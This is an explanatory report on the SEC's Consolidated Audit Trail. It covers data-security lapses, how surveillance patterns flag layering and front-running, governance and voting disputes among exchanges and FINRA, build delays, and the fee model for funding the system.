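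A breach of the SEC's own systems has added to the worry. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system that companies use to file reports with the SEC, through a flaw in the part for test filings, and stole earnings announcements before publication. In 2019 the SEC charged nine defendants and alleged that traders had used at least 157 of the announcements to make at least $4.1 million. The breach didn't involve CAT data, because no firm had yet reported any. But it showed that thieves can profit from market information without stealing anyone's identity, a risk that removing names from the CAT doesn't address.

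People with permission to use a system can also misuse it. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that the CAT must be able to serve at least 3,000 users at once, including staff of the SEC, the SROs and the Plan Processor, as well as outside contractors. This figure is a minimum capacity, so it doesn't show how many people use the data, but the number with access is clearly large.

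Randall also reported on an SEC data lapse that became public in July 2026. The SEC's inspector general found that an employee, since retired, had opened the enforcement division's case management system at home without authorization and let her adult son look at an active investigation. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025. Federal prosecutors declined to charge either of them.

This lapse didn't involve CAT data either, but the American Securities Association, which represents brokers and financial advisers, called it proof of what happens when thousands of people can see sensitive data. The association wants the SEC to abolish individual customer codes. The incident isn't evidence about the CAT's own defenses, but it does illustrate a risk that encryption can't remove, since the employee already had access to the system.

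The CAT has controls aimed at such people. Users must prove their identity with more than a password and can see only the data their role allows. Staff with access to trading data need separate approval to use the customer database, and the Plan Processor logs their queries. The rules forbid commercial use of the pooled data, and private litigants can't use it. These measures make misuse riskier to attempt, but a log helps only if someone reviews it and can tell an improper search from a proper one. In its concept release, the SEC asked what would stop a bad actor from using the CAT to watch someone out of personal, competitive or political animus, and whether artificial intelligence could help detect misuse.

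CAT data may be most at risk after regulators download them. In August 2020 the SEC proposed rules that would have moved much of the regulators' analysis into secure workspaces within the CAT and limited what they could download. The SEC had not put those rules in force by April 2026, when it was again asking whether the plan needed more controls on downloaded data. The plan still requires only that each SRO's security policies be "comparable" to the CAT's own, so downloaded data may be less secure than data held in the CAT.

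If the SEC took over the CAT, as it proposed in November 2026, the government would hold the trading records itself instead of accessing them through a company owned by the SROs. The SEC would then be directly responsible for protecting them. That would answer some complaints about who is accountable for a breach, but would be unlikely to reassure people who object to the government having the records at all.

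## How regulators turn the data into cases

Regulators look for misconduct in the CAT by running programs that search for suspicious sequences of events. FINRA calls these programs surveillance "patterns" and runs them on CAT data combined with its own trade reports, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. When a pattern finds a match, it produces an alert, which gives staff a reason to look more closely but doesn't show that anyone broke a rule.

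### A pattern for layering

Layering suits this kind of search because it follows a regular sequence of false orders at several prices, a trade in the other direction, and then cancellations. The numbers in the simple pattern below are invented. Regulators have good reason to keep their real limits secret, since a spoofer who knew them could stay just under them.

1. The inputs are one customer's orders, trades and cancellations in one stock, from every exchange and broker, sorted by time.
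2. The time window is ten seconds.
3. The thresholds define an episode. Within the window, the customer must enter at least four orders at different prices on one side of the market, trade on the other side, and cancel at least 90% of the shares in those orders within two seconds of the trade. The cancelled shares must be at least ten times the shares traded.
4. The score for an episode is the number of shares cancelled divided by the number traded.
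5. The program adds up the customer's scores for the day and issues an alert if the total reaches 100.

The spoofer with customer code (CCID) 5512 has accounts at brokers A and B. She wants to sell 1,000 shares of a stock whose best bid is $20.00, and she spreads her false orders over exchanges X and Y.

| Time | Exchange | Broker | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.0 | X | A | Enters order to buy 3,000 at $19.99 |
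| 10:00:00.4 | Y | A | Enters order to buy 3,000 at $19.98 |
| 10:00:00.8 | X | A | Enters order to buy 3,000 at $19.97 |
| 10:00:01.2 | Y | A | Enters order to buy 3,000 at $19.96 |
| 10:00:03.0 | Y | B | Sells 1,000 at $20.03 |
| 10:00:03.5 | X | A | Cancels both buy orders, 6,000 shares |
| 10:00:03.6 | Y | A | Cancels both buy orders, 6,000 shares |

After her fourth order, other traders react to the apparent demand and raise the best bid to $20.03, and she sells at that price. The sequence meets every threshold, and 12,000 shares cancelled against 1,000 sold gives a score of 12. One episode earns her only $30 more than selling at $20.00 would have, so she has to repeat it many times to make much money. Her ninth episode of the day brings her total score to 108 and sets off an alert.

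A search for the same pattern would find nothing in either exchange's own records. Staff at X have two cancelled buy orders and no sale. Staff at Y have two cancelled buy orders from broker A and a sale from broker B, and can't tell that one customer was behind both. Even if they guessed, two orders are too few to meet the thresholds, and 6,000 shares are only six times the sale. Y could loosen its thresholds, but traders cancel a couple of orders and then trade the other way so often that its staff would have far too many alerts to check. Broker A has all four buy orders but not the sale.

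The pattern works only if the spoofer has the same customer code at both brokers. If FINRA waits for the linked data, it can't run the pattern until six trading days after the orders.

### Why most alerts could be false

Honest traders can produce the same sequence. A market maker keeps both buy and sell orders open, and after a sale it may cancel its old bids to enter new ones at better prices. A large company may have several traders who work separately under one customer code, so one trader's cancelled buy orders can appear next to another's sale.

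Even a rare coincidence produces many false alarms in a market this size. Suppose the program checks two million combinations of customer and stock each day, and 20 of them contain real layering. The table compares two alert levels, assuming a reviewer spends half an hour on each alert and works eight hours a day.

| | Alert at 100 | Alert at 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |
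| Innocent cases flagged | 2,000 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 10.7% |
| Reviewers needed | 126 | 7 |

At the lower level, the program flags only one innocent case in a thousand, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false. The higher level makes the work manageable but misses eight real cases a day instead of two. A regulator with limited staff might reasonably choose the higher level, since the program has more chances to catch spoofers who repeat the offence.

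Staff can tune a pattern by running it on old data with different thresholds and seeing which ones would have caught known offenders. They can count false alarms by reviewing the alerts. Missed cases are much harder to count, because nobody has a list of all the layering that took place. Staff could insert invented episodes into a copy of the data and count how many the program finds, but that tests only the methods they thought of.

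Machine learning is another way to sort alerts. A program can learn from past reviews how the alerts that staff pursued differed from those they closed, and then rank new ones. It may also repeat the reviewers' mistakes, for example by giving a low rank to a kind of manipulation they always dismissed. Staff may also find it harder to explain why the program flagged a particular trader than why a fixed threshold did.

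In 2025 FINRA spent $7.1 million updating its surveillance systems. This included improving the surveillance patterns and the review of their results, and moving its insider trading platform into the main surveillance platform. It spent another $6.4 million on its advanced analytics program, which included work on generative AI. FINRA gave no measure of whether its alerts had become more accurate.

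### From alert to charge

A reviewer first needs to rule out bad data, because a wrong code or time stamp could make honest trading look suspicious. Goldman Sachs's reporting errors went on for three years. If the data are accurate, the reviewer can replay the market around each episode and check for news that would explain the cancellations. The reviewer can also look at the customer's trading on other days, since nine episodes on one afternoon might be chance, but nine every afternoon for a month would be hard to explain innocently.

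Next the staff ask the broker who the customer is, usually through electronic blue sheets. They may also ask the broker and the customer to explain the orders. Spoofing depends on intent, so messages, testimony or the instructions in a trading program may matter more than additional order data.

FINRA can discipline only its member firms and the people who work for them. If the suspect is an outside customer, FINRA refers the matter to the SEC, which can bring civil charges, or to another authority. Prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges.

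FINRA's *Key Statistics* and FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) give figures for the two ends of this process.

| Year | Market events processed per day | Referrals to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315.4 billion | 1,781 |
| 2021 | 336.6 billion | 1,651 |
| 2022 | 521.0 billion | 1,615 |
| 2023 | 546.1 billion | 1,935 |
| 2024 | 716.0 billion | 1,369 |
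| 2025 | 884.9 billion | 1,729 |

The number of events nearly tripled while referrals stayed roughly level, but surveillance didn't necessarily get worse. Much of the extra data consists of options quotes, and a market maker can update its quotes more often without committing more offences. Referrals can also begin with complaints, of which FINRA received about 15,000 in 2025, or with examinations of firms. FINRA's insider trading program alone made over 450 referrals in 2023, which would be a little under a quarter of that year's total. The 2025 figure may not be strictly comparable with the others, since FINRA described the category in slightly different words.

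*Key Statistics* doesn't give the number of surveillance alerts that come between the events and the referrals, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how many alerts were false. FINRA reported more than 6,500 investigations and examinations for cause in 2025, including unfinished ones, but these cover all kinds of misconduct.

### The front-running case that credits the CAT

In December 2022 the SEC brought civil charges against Lawrence Billimek, a trader at a large asset manager, and Alan Williams, a securities industry veteran. The SEC (2022) said its staff had used the CAT to uncover Williams's trading and work out how he profited.

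Billimek allegedly told Williams which stocks his employer was about to buy or sell in bulk, so that Williams could trade first. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), Williams exchanged texts with a prepaid phone on the morning of 8 July 2022 and then bought 69,000 shares of a beverage company between 10:00 and 10:32. The asset manager's funds bought at least 64,343 shares between 10:35 and 10:43. Williams sold all his shares at 10:43. He did the same twice more that day and made about $169,900, or roughly a dollar a share.

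The SEC identified such trades with a test much like a surveillance pattern. It looked for combinations of stock and day on which Williams traded in the same direction as the funds, opened his position before their trades and closed it afterwards the same day. It found 1,697 between September 2016 and August 2022. Williams made at least $47.3 million on trades that overlapped with the funds', an average of about $28,000 per combination.

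His success rate was also suspicious. The SEC measured it as the share of the money he invested that went into profitable trades. Before September 2016, this share ranged from less than 20% to more than 70%, depending on the month. After that it was mostly above 90%, and it was 97% on the trades that overlapped with the funds' trades. The SEC put the odds of so much overlap occurring by chance at less than one in a trillion.

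These figures make coincidence very unlikely, but they don't show who tipped Williams off, so the SEC relied on evidence from outside the market to establish that. Of 1,465 texts sent from one prepaid phone over five months, 1,460 went to Williams. A later prepaid phone was regularly in about the same place as Billimek's own phone. Williams had also transferred at least $540,000 to Billimek's bank account. The Department of Justice, which brought a parallel criminal case, also described prepaid phones and more than a thousand front-running trades.

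The SEC probably did not need the CAT to prove this case. The complaint rests on executed trades, their times, and phone and bank records, and does not mention the CAT. The alleged scheme began in 2016, but according to SIFMA's *Government in the Dark*, trading data have flowed into the CAT only since 2020, so staff must have found the earlier trades elsewhere. Once they suspected Williams, they could have obtained his trades from his brokers and the asset manager's trades from the asset manager itself.

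The CAT probably mattered more in finding Williams. Without a suspect, staff would have had to compare the funds' trades in hundreds of stocks with those of every other account in the market. Blue sheets work poorly for a search that wide, while a program with access to the CAT can compare every customer with every large fund. But the SEC didn't say what prompted it to look. If a tip had already pointed to him, the CAT may only have saved time. The alleged trading continued for about two years after the CAT began to receive such data.

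### Cases where the CAT's role is less clear

Other SEC cases began with data analysis, but it isn't clear that they needed the CAT. According to the SEC's *Anthony Viggiano, CPA*, an insider trading case against Viggiano started in the Analysis and Detection Center, an SEC enforcement team that uses data tools to look for suspicious trading. Two cases over the takeover of NeoPhotonics, a technology company, also began there. In one, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Insider Trading & Disclosure Updates*, a man named Wong allegedly made $62,500 by buying 10,000 shares one week before the announcement.

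The SEC was already using blue sheets to find purchases like Wong's decades before the CAT. The CAT could still have made the search faster, or shown that a buyer had accounts at several brokers, but crediting it with the whole case would be an overstatement. Layering across exchanges and brokers is a much better test of the CAT's value, because regulators can't detect it from blue sheets.

Regulators also use the CAT for work that doesn't lead to charges. FINRA uses it to decide which parts of a firm's business to examine, and says this reduces how much data it has to request from firms. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, wrote in *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding Model* that the agency was already using CAT data in its rulemaking and in its studies of payment for order flow, the fees that market makers pay brokers for sending them orders. SIFMA called the use of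 the data in major rulemakings "very problematic". The complaint has some merit, since brokers and academics who can't get the data can't check the SEC's calculations.

The CAT is probably most clearly an advantage in reconstructing crashes, but so far this is inferred from the system's design. Measuring the benefit would require the SEC to publish how long it took to reconstruct an event like the 2010 crash with CAT data, and how much of the market the reconstruction covered.

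### Does the CAT pay for itself?

FINRA's fines fall far short of the CAT's cost. In 2025, FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines for violations of all kinds, most of them unrelated to the CAT, and ordered firms and individuals to pay $17.1 million in restitution. The CAT's budget that year was $248 million, although later cuts reduced the 2026 budget to $156 million, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group that campaigns for competitive US capital markets.

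Fines are a poor measure of the benefit because surveillance is meant to prevent losses. Williams's alleged profits came to about $8 million a year. If the funds' investors lost roughly that much, then each year the CAT would have to end about 20 schemes of that size one year sooner than regulators otherwise would to save investors $156 million. This calculation leaves out brokers' reporting costs, which would raise the target, and deterrence, which could make the CAT worthwhile even if it produced few cases.

 

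FINRA told the SEC in June 2026 that the CAT had "undoubtedly strengthened" detection of fraud, insider trading and manipulation. That may well be true, but FINRA supported the claim by describing what the CAT can do and did not compare detection before and after its introduction. Referral figures can't settle the matter either, because better surveillance could raise referrals by catching more offenders or lower them by deterring others.

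Many critics attack the CAT's cost, its legality or its collection of personal data without asking whether the older sources would be enough. The SEC asked which regulatory uses the CAT must support. The CEI, a free-market think tank, suggested that the SEC ask instead how the CAT exceeds the agency's powers and threatens Americans' rights. On that view, even a very effective CAT would be unacceptable.

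There is still an argument for the older sources. Blue sheets are enough for many insider trading cases, and FINRA made slightly more referrals in 2020, when OATS was still running, than in 2025.

FINRA replied that OATS had gaps and that merging it with the exchanges' data took work. The SEC added that the CAT is now regulators' only source of order-level information across markets. FINRA's reply is convincing for layering, because OATS didn't identify customers across brokers, but weaker for insider trading, where the older sources had most of what investigators needed.

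Even people who accept the need for a CAT disagree about how much of it is useful. The SROs' own company argued that re-processing late records costs a lot and adds little regulatory benefit, according to the law firm Katten. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation went further, saying in June 2026 that the recent cuts, including the removal of personal data, had lowered costs without impairing core surveillance. The SEC had approved the last of those cuts only a few months earlier, so nobody yet had much experience of the reduced system.

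FINRA and the SEC could properly evaluate what the combined data adds. They could take a random sample of closed cases and have staff who didn't work on them judge whether blue sheets and exchange data alone would have revealed the misconduct, and how much longer the work would have taken. They could also run the same search for layering on each exchange's data separately and then on the combined data, and publish how many confirmed cases appear only in the second search.

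## Who builds and governs the system

Rule 613 required FINRA and all the exchanges to build the CAT together, although many of the exchanges compete for the same trades. Neither the SEC nor FINRA runs it alone. OATS was simpler because FINRA was its sole owner. FINRA also owns the system that collects electronic blue sheets, and it licenses that system to the SEC.

### Who does what

The SROs own the CAT in equal shares through a Delaware company, Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC, and the CAT NMS Plan is also the company's operating agreement. An Operating Committee, on which each SRO has one vote, makes almost all the company's decisions and generally meets every two weeks. The committee hires the Plan Processor, now FINRA CAT, as a vendor.

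| | Owns the CAT | Votes on the committee | Supplies data | Uses data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FINRA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broker-dealers | No | No, but some advise it | Yes | No |
| SEC | No | No, but it approves changes to the plan | No | Yes |

FINRA's position is awkward because its subsidiary works for a committee on which FINRA votes. But the plan provides for excluding a member from a particular vote, and FINRA has only one vote.

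One person may vote on the committee for several exchanges in the same corporate group. The SEC also pointed out in its concept release that the plan sets no conditions on whom an SRO may appoint, so the SROs can send junior staff to run a very large technology project. The SEC later tried to involve their chief executives.

### How a design change gets decided

The March 2026 amendment that ended the CAT's daily interim links went through these steps:

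1. The Operating Committee agrees on a proposal. Some decisions need a majority and others need two thirds. Both thresholds count every member entitled to vote, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.
2. The company files the proposal with the SEC under Rule 608, which governs national market system plans. It did so on 17 December 2025.
3. The SEC publishes the proposal, as it did on 31 December, and anyone may comment. For most brokers, this is the main chance to object.
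4. The SROs revise the proposal if necessary. In January the SEC approved a separate amendment on customer data, which altered the plan's wording. On 24 February the committee's chair asked the SEC to update the December proposal to match.
5. The SEC decides, and it can make changes of its own, as it did here to the rules on who may request interim links. It approved this proposal on 27 March.
6. FINRA CAT changes the system. If firms must report differently, it also publishes new technical specifications, and they rewrite their software.

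The SEC issued its decision 100 days after the filing. The filing also described two changes that would have saved more, but the SROs did not formally propose them. One would have shortened the time for linking records. Describing the changes let the SROs raise them with the SEC without committing to them.

An amendment that only adds a new exchange to the plan takes effect as soon as the SROs file it. Contentious changes take longer, as the releases listed in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) show. In June 2022 the SROs proposed new terms for the agreement that firms sign to report. They wanted to remove an arbitration clause, change the governing law, and add a jury waiver, a disclaimer of warranties and a clause on where disputes must be heard. In September they filed a version without the three additions, and the SEC approved it in March 2023.

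In September 2025 the SEC relaxed several requirements on its own initiative, and it can also amend the plan without waiting for the SROs. The SROs need the SEC's agreement to drop a function that the plan requires. The SEC therefore has the final say on what the CAT must do, while the committee manages the contractor and the budget.

### Twelve years from rule to completion

The table compares the original deadlines with what happened.

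| Step | Original date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| SROs submit a plan | Spring 2013 | September 2014, with a replacement in February 2015 |
| SROs choose a Plan Processor | 15 January 2017 | 17 January 2017 |
| Exchanges and FINRA start reporting | 15 November 2017 | 15 November 2018, without links or search tools |
| Plan Processor publishes final specifications for brokers' order reports | 15 November 2017 | Still in draft in April 2019 |
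| Brokers start reporting | 15 November 2018, or a year later for small firms | From 2020, in five phases |
| System complete | November 2019, the last reporting deadline | 15 July 2024, according to the SROs |

The SEC approved the plan in November 2016, more than four years after it adopted Rule 613. The SROs were responsible for only part of that time. They took 26 months to submit their first version, which they later replaced. The SEC then took 14 months to publish the replacement for comment and almost seven more to approve it.

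In January 2017 the SROs chose Thesys Technologies, a financial technology company, to build the system. They signed the contract on 6 April, which left Thesys just over seven months before the exchanges and FINRA had to start reporting.

In the summer of 2017, the SROs were still assuring the industry that the project was on schedule. On 13 November, two days before the deadline, they asked for another year for themselves and another 17 months for brokers. The SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, said he would not support an extension on those terms, and the SEC did not grant it. The exchanges and FINRA started exactly a year late anyway, and brokers started even later than the SROs had requested.

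The exchanges and FINRA began sending data in November 2018, but the system could not link the records and regulators could not search them. The SROs said Thesys would supply the missing functions by 31 March 2019. Instead, on 1 February they announced they were replacing Thesys, and on 26 February the committee chose FINRA as the replacement.

### Was the committee to blame?

SEC staff thought the project's governance was part of the problem. According to the SEC's *Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan* (2019), the staff wrote to the SROs in May 2018, asking them to streamline their decision-making and have their senior people focus on the work. The staff also wanted a full plan with dates, which the SROs supplied three weeks later, but they soon fell behind on that as well.

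The SEC blamed the SROs for the result, but it was not neutral, because it had required them to build the system jointly. Its diagnosis is still plausible, since competing businesses had to agree on major decisions and none of them was in charge of the whole project. The options exchanges had also built COATS together, and they finished about three years late.

The choice of contractor probably mattered at least as much. The SROs were responsible for choosing and supervising Thesys, but a single owner can also hire a contractor that fails to deliver. FINRA, which had about two decades of experience with OATS, took over under the same committee and voting rules, and brokers began reporting the next year. The SEC was also pushing harder by then, so FINRA's experience doesn't fully explain the progress. In January 2019 Clayton appointed an adviser, Manisha Kimmel, to coordinate the SEC's monitoring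 of the project.

The original timetable was also tight. The SROs had a year from the plan's approval to start reporting, and they spent almost five months of it choosing Thesys and agreeing on a contract.

Each delay held up the next stage. Brokers could not finish their reporting software without final specifications, and the test system they were supposed to get in May 2018 was also late. In April 2020 the SEC approved a phased timetable for brokers, with some allowance for the COVID-19 pandemic. But brokers were already 17 months behind the original schedule, so the pandemic explains little of their late start.

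In April 2019, the SROs expected brokers to be reporting everything, including customer information, by July 2022. They declared the system complete two years after that date, but it still lacked some of what was in the 2016 plan. A year and a half after the declaration, the SEC's *Order Extending Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2026) continued to excuse some firms from linking customers' orders to the combined orders they send to market.

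### Penalties for missed milestones

In September 2019, the SEC proposed penalties for further delay, and it adopted a version of them in May 2020. The SROs expected to recover part of the CAT's cost from brokers, and the new rules reduced what they could recover if they missed certain milestones. As a hypothetical example, if they had planned to charge brokers $40 million for one stage of the work and lateness reduced that by a quarter, the exchanges and FINRA would have had to cover the other $10 million themselves. The penalty could work because, without it, the SROs could hope to pass much of the cost of their delays on to brokers, who had no vote.

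The SEC's proposal also required the SROs to publish a plan with dated milestones and then quarterly progress reports. The committee had to send each document to the chief executive or a similarly senior officer of every SRO, and two thirds of the committee then had to approve it. These requirements would have made it harder for the SROs to keep offering assurances until two days before a deadline.

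It is hard to tell how well the penalties worked, because the SEC introduced them soon after FINRA took over and at about the time brokers started reporting. The penalties may also have encouraged the SROs to declare a stage complete as soon as they could. Whenever the SEC excused the SROs from a requirement, it reduced the work needed to complete a stage.

### Four groups with 21 votes

FINRA's main complaint is that the voting system favors companies that own several exchanges. In an October 2025 letter to the SEC, it said four groups held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on the other SROs. The SEC's list of the 27 SROs shows how the votes are divided.

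| Owner | Votes |
|---|---|
| Cboe | 6 |
| Nasdaq | 6 |
| NYSE | 5 |
| MIAX | 4 |
| FINRA | 1 |
| Five other exchanges, one vote each | 5 |

A majority is 14 votes, so any three of the four groups can pass a decision on their own. The four groups together have more than the 18 votes needed for two thirds, so FINRA and the five independent exchanges can't block a decision even if they all vote together. FINRA has the same single vote as the smallest exchange, although it oversees brokers' off-exchange trading.

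By November 2026 there were 29 SROs, which raises the thresholds to 15 and 20. The groups' 21 votes are still enough for either.

One argument for giving each exchange a vote is that each has its own registration and legal duty to enforce the rules, and each owns an equal share of the company. But a group that opens another exchange gets another vote without necessarily taking on a larger share of the CAT's costs or handling more trading. FINRA's numbers show that the groups could dominate the committee, but not that they have voted together. Outsiders can't easily check whether they have, and the SEC has asked whether the committee should publish more about its deliberations.

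The market maker Citadel Securities suggested in 2023 that the CAT copy the voting rules of another joint plan, which governs the public feeds of stock prices. Under that plan's current rules, each exchange group has one vote and gets a second if it had more than 15% of stock trading in four of the previous six months. With these rules, the CAT's 27 SROs would have 13 votes if three of the four groups qualified for a second. The four groups would hold seven, still a majority but short of the nine needed for two thirds.

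Citadel Securities also wanted every funding decision to require a two-thirds vote. That would do little under the present vote count, because the four groups already have enough votes.

The SEC has similarly criticized the plans for public price feeds, where a few exchange groups also held much of the voting power. The conflict of interest was greater there, because the exchanges sell their own, more detailed data and might gain from a weak public feed. SROs can't sell the pooled CAT data, so the dispute over CAT votes is mainly about who pays.

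### Why brokers can't vote

Rule 613 provides for an Advisory Committee of brokers and other outsiders. Its members may attend the Operating Committee's meetings, receive information about the system and give their views. But a majority of the SROs can decide to meet without them, and the Operating Committee can withhold information it reasonably considers confidential.

The Principal Traders Group says this arrangement has shut market participants out of key decisions on the CAT's design, scope and budget. Citadel Securities says the Operating Committee can ignore the advice and has done so. The delays mattered to brokers because they had to plan their own software around dates that kept changing.

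There is also good reason to be wary of giving brokers votes. Regulators use the CAT to catch brokers' misconduct, so a broker could vote against a useful function because it might expose the broker's own trading. Exchanges have a similar conflict, because the SEC uses the CAT to oversee them. But exchanges have a legal duty to police their members and need the data to do it, whereas brokers don't use the pooled data.

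The courts have largely settled that brokers can't vote on the CAT's operating committee under current law. In *Nasdaq Stock Market v. SEC* (2022), a case about the plan for public price feeds, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that people who don't represent an SRO can't vote on such a plan's operating committee. The court relied on section 11A of the Exchange Act, which lets the SEC have SROs act jointly. The SEC can still count votes by exchange group, as the price-feed plan does. To give brokers a vote, it would probably need a new law or a different structure for the CAT.

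### Requirements without a bill

The SEC decides what the CAT must do and uses the data, but it doesn't fund the system from its own budget. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* calls the SEC the main beneficiary and says it has no incentive to control the cost. According to SIFMA, brokers pay most of that cost and have no direct say in how the system is run.

The SROs said they did not need the interim links, which the SEC required every trading day. Based on the estimated price of a single run on request, daily runs would cost about $2 million to $3 million a year. The SEC might well have dropped the daily requirement sooner if it had been paying for the links itself.

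The SROs have little power to refuse such requirements. In December 2020 the SEC issued two orders that temporarily excused the SROs from parts of the plan, and at least one order set conditions. In July 2022 the SEC denied requests to suspend parts of both orders.

According to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), the SEC says that disputes over cost and priorities have been hard to resolve because each exchange has a vote and the SEC has none. It also says that those who pay for the CAT have never fully controlled what it does, which is consistent with SIFMA's complaint. The SEC can order a function but must leave management of the contractor that builds it to the committee, which can't remove a function it considers wasteful.

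If the SEC took over the CAT, as it proposed in November 2026, it would control both the requirements and the contractor. The exchanges and FINRA would lose their votes but would still need the data to police their members. Brokers might not gain much influence. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) promised market participants "a voice" after the change, but brokers already have one on the Advisory Committee, and they complain that the SROs can ignore it.

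## Who pays, and the 2026 proposal for SEC control

When the SEC approved the CAT NMS Plan in 2016, it estimated that the system would cost $55.8 million a year to run. The SROs' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and their 2026 budget is about $156 million, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026), a summary of the SEC's concept release. The exchanges, FINRA and brokers have argued for years over how to split the cost. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself and pay for it with money from Congress.

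### What the money buys

Most of the budget pays for computing power and storage, which the Plan Processor rents from a cloud provider. The SROs also pay the processor to operate and change the system, and the system that creates customer codes has its own costs. A smaller part goes to lawyers, consultants, insurers and administrators for the SROs' company, Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC (CAT LLC).

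The CAT's cost grew mainly because the amount of data did, largely through options quotes. The SEC's estimate came to about $3.8 million per trillion records, using the 2016 plan's forecast of 14.6 trillion records a year. The first 2025 budget would come to about $1.6 million per trillion at 2024's volume of 154 trillion events. That is less than half the cost per event that the SEC expected, for more than ten times as many events. The lower cost per event doesn't prove that the SROs ran the system efficiently. Computing has become cheaper since 2016, and the 2026 budget is much smaller now that the SEC has relaxed some of its requirements.

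Tight deadlines also raise the cost. The CAT's computers would have to handle about 14 million events a second to link an average day's events from 2024 in 12 hours, or fewer than 5 million a second if they had 36 hours. The total work is the same, but the processor would have to rent three times as many machines at once and couldn't wait for cheaper capacity. Late reports also cost money, because the processor has to reopen order histories it has already linked.

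CAT LLC blames brokers for a large part of these costs. Its arguments appear in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), which approved the current fees in March. The company said brokers handle orders in so many ways that the CAT must support hundreds of reporting scenarios. It also said that brokers send more late data and corrections than the SROs do, and that only brokers have customers, whose accounts the CAT must identify.

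Citadel Securities, the market maker, replied that the Operating Committee itself had said strict processing requirements add significantly to costs. Both explanations are plausible, since a late report costs more to fix when the linking deadline is tight. The Plan Processor could help settle the question by publishing how much computing time it spends on late broker reports.

None of these budgets includes what brokers spend on their own reporting. A broker needs software to create the reports, staff to correct errors, and accurate clocks. Citadel Securities said that, counting these expenses, brokers already bear nearly all CAT-related costs, at a much higher rate than the SEC estimated in 2016. It wanted the fee model to account for these expenses. CAT LLC answered that no regulatory fee had ever depended on firms' compliance costs.

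Changes that save the CAT money can raise costs for brokers, and vice versa. For example, if everyone had to report in a single format, FINRA CAT would no longer have to convert files, but some brokers would have to rewrite their software.

### Charging for messages or for trades

Under the 2016 plan, brokers were to pay fixed fees tiered by their message traffic (the number of orders, quotes, changes and cancellations they sent). Exchanges and alternative trading systems were to pay fees tiered by market share. Charging for messages makes some sense because the CAT has to process and store each one.

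But market makers send far more messages than anyone else. There are roughly 3,600 options quotes for each contract traded, based on quotes from March 2025 and trading from early 2026. A market maker could cut its bill by updating its quotes less often, but investors would then get worse or staler prices. According to Citadel Securities, the Operating Committee later conceded that the way a 2021 version of the fees divided costs might harm competition and liquidity.

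The SROs proposed, withdrew and refiled several models before the SEC approved one in September 2023 that charges for trades instead. Three parties pay a fee on each trade: the broker that executes it for the buyer, the broker that executes it for the seller, and the SRO responsible for the market (FINRA for off-exchange trades).

The unit of charge is the executed equivalent share, which puts different securities on one scale:

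- A share of a listed stock counts as 1.
- An options contract counts as the number of shares it covers, usually 100.
- A share of an over-the-counter stock counts as 0.01.

The figure for over-the-counter stocks is low because many of them cost less than a cent a share. A trade of a million shares may be worth only a few thousand dollars.

The Operating Committee sets the fee rate from the CAT's budget and the trading volume it expects, and adjusts the rate during the year:

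*Fee rate = budgeted costs ÷ projected executed equivalent shares*

*Each party's fee = executed equivalent shares in the trade × 1/3 × fee rate*

Brokers can owe a second charge, the Historical CAT Assessment, for costs the SROs covered by lending money to the company before any fees existed. For each trade, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each repay a third, and the SROs cover their own third by cancelling some of the loans. The rate is $0.000002, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Makes Brokers Pay for Old Audit Trail Costs*.

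To see how the two charges work together, suppose the SROs need to recover the full $156 million budget in a year and expect 6.5 trillion executed equivalent shares, an assumed volume. The rate for current costs would then be $0.000024 per executed equivalent share.

| Trade | Executed equivalent shares | Each party's fee for current costs, at the assumed rate | Each broker's fee for past costs, at $0.000002 |
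|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 listed shares | 10,000 | 8 cents | 0.67 cents |
| 100 options contracts | 10,000 | 8 cents | 0.67 cents |
| 10,000 over-the-counter shares | 100 | 0.08 cents | 0.0067 cents |

At $20 a share, the first trade is worth $200,000. The CAT would collect 24 cents from it for current costs, and the two brokers together would pay another 1.3 cents for past costs. These amounts are tiny for an ordinary investor, but a market maker that buys or sells a billion listed shares a day would pay about $8,700 a day, or $2.2 million over a year of 250 trading days.

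This model is simple to run. The CAT already contains the trade data, so FINRA CAT can calculate every bill and brokers can check theirs. The SEC called executed volume a reasonable proxy for the costs a firm imposes on the system, but it is a loose one, because a trader who enters and cancels a million orders without trading pays nothing.

The fee also applies only to brokers that execute trades. A small broker that sends all its orders to another firm may never receive a bill, although the other firm may charge it more. Citadel Securities complained that a few firms would pay most of the brokers' share.

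### Two thirds of the cost, or all of it

Citadel Securities argued in 2023 that brokers would pay more than the two thirds assigned to them under the equal split. It estimated that FINRA would pay 11% of total costs and the exchanges 22%, together making up the SROs' third. FINRA would recover its 11% from its member brokers, raising the brokers' share to 78%. If the exchanges also passed on their share, brokers would pay everything, and the organizations that vote on the budget would have no financial reason to control it.

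CAT LLC replied that the Exchange Act lets SROs charge their members for regulatory costs, subject to SEC review. It also said that brokers can pass their own fees on to customers, so they might end up with no burden. That may be true of a broker with retail customers, but a market maker trading for itself has no customer to bill. Neither point addresses the objection that everyone with a say in the budget has little reason to resist a larger one if they can pass the cost to someone else.

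FINRA, itself an SRO, also objected to the model. It said it would bear the largest share of any SRO and that CAT LLC had not justified splitting costs into equal thirds. It also wanted the SEC to make CAT LLC analyze alternatives, such as dividing costs by who causes them or who benefits from the CAT.

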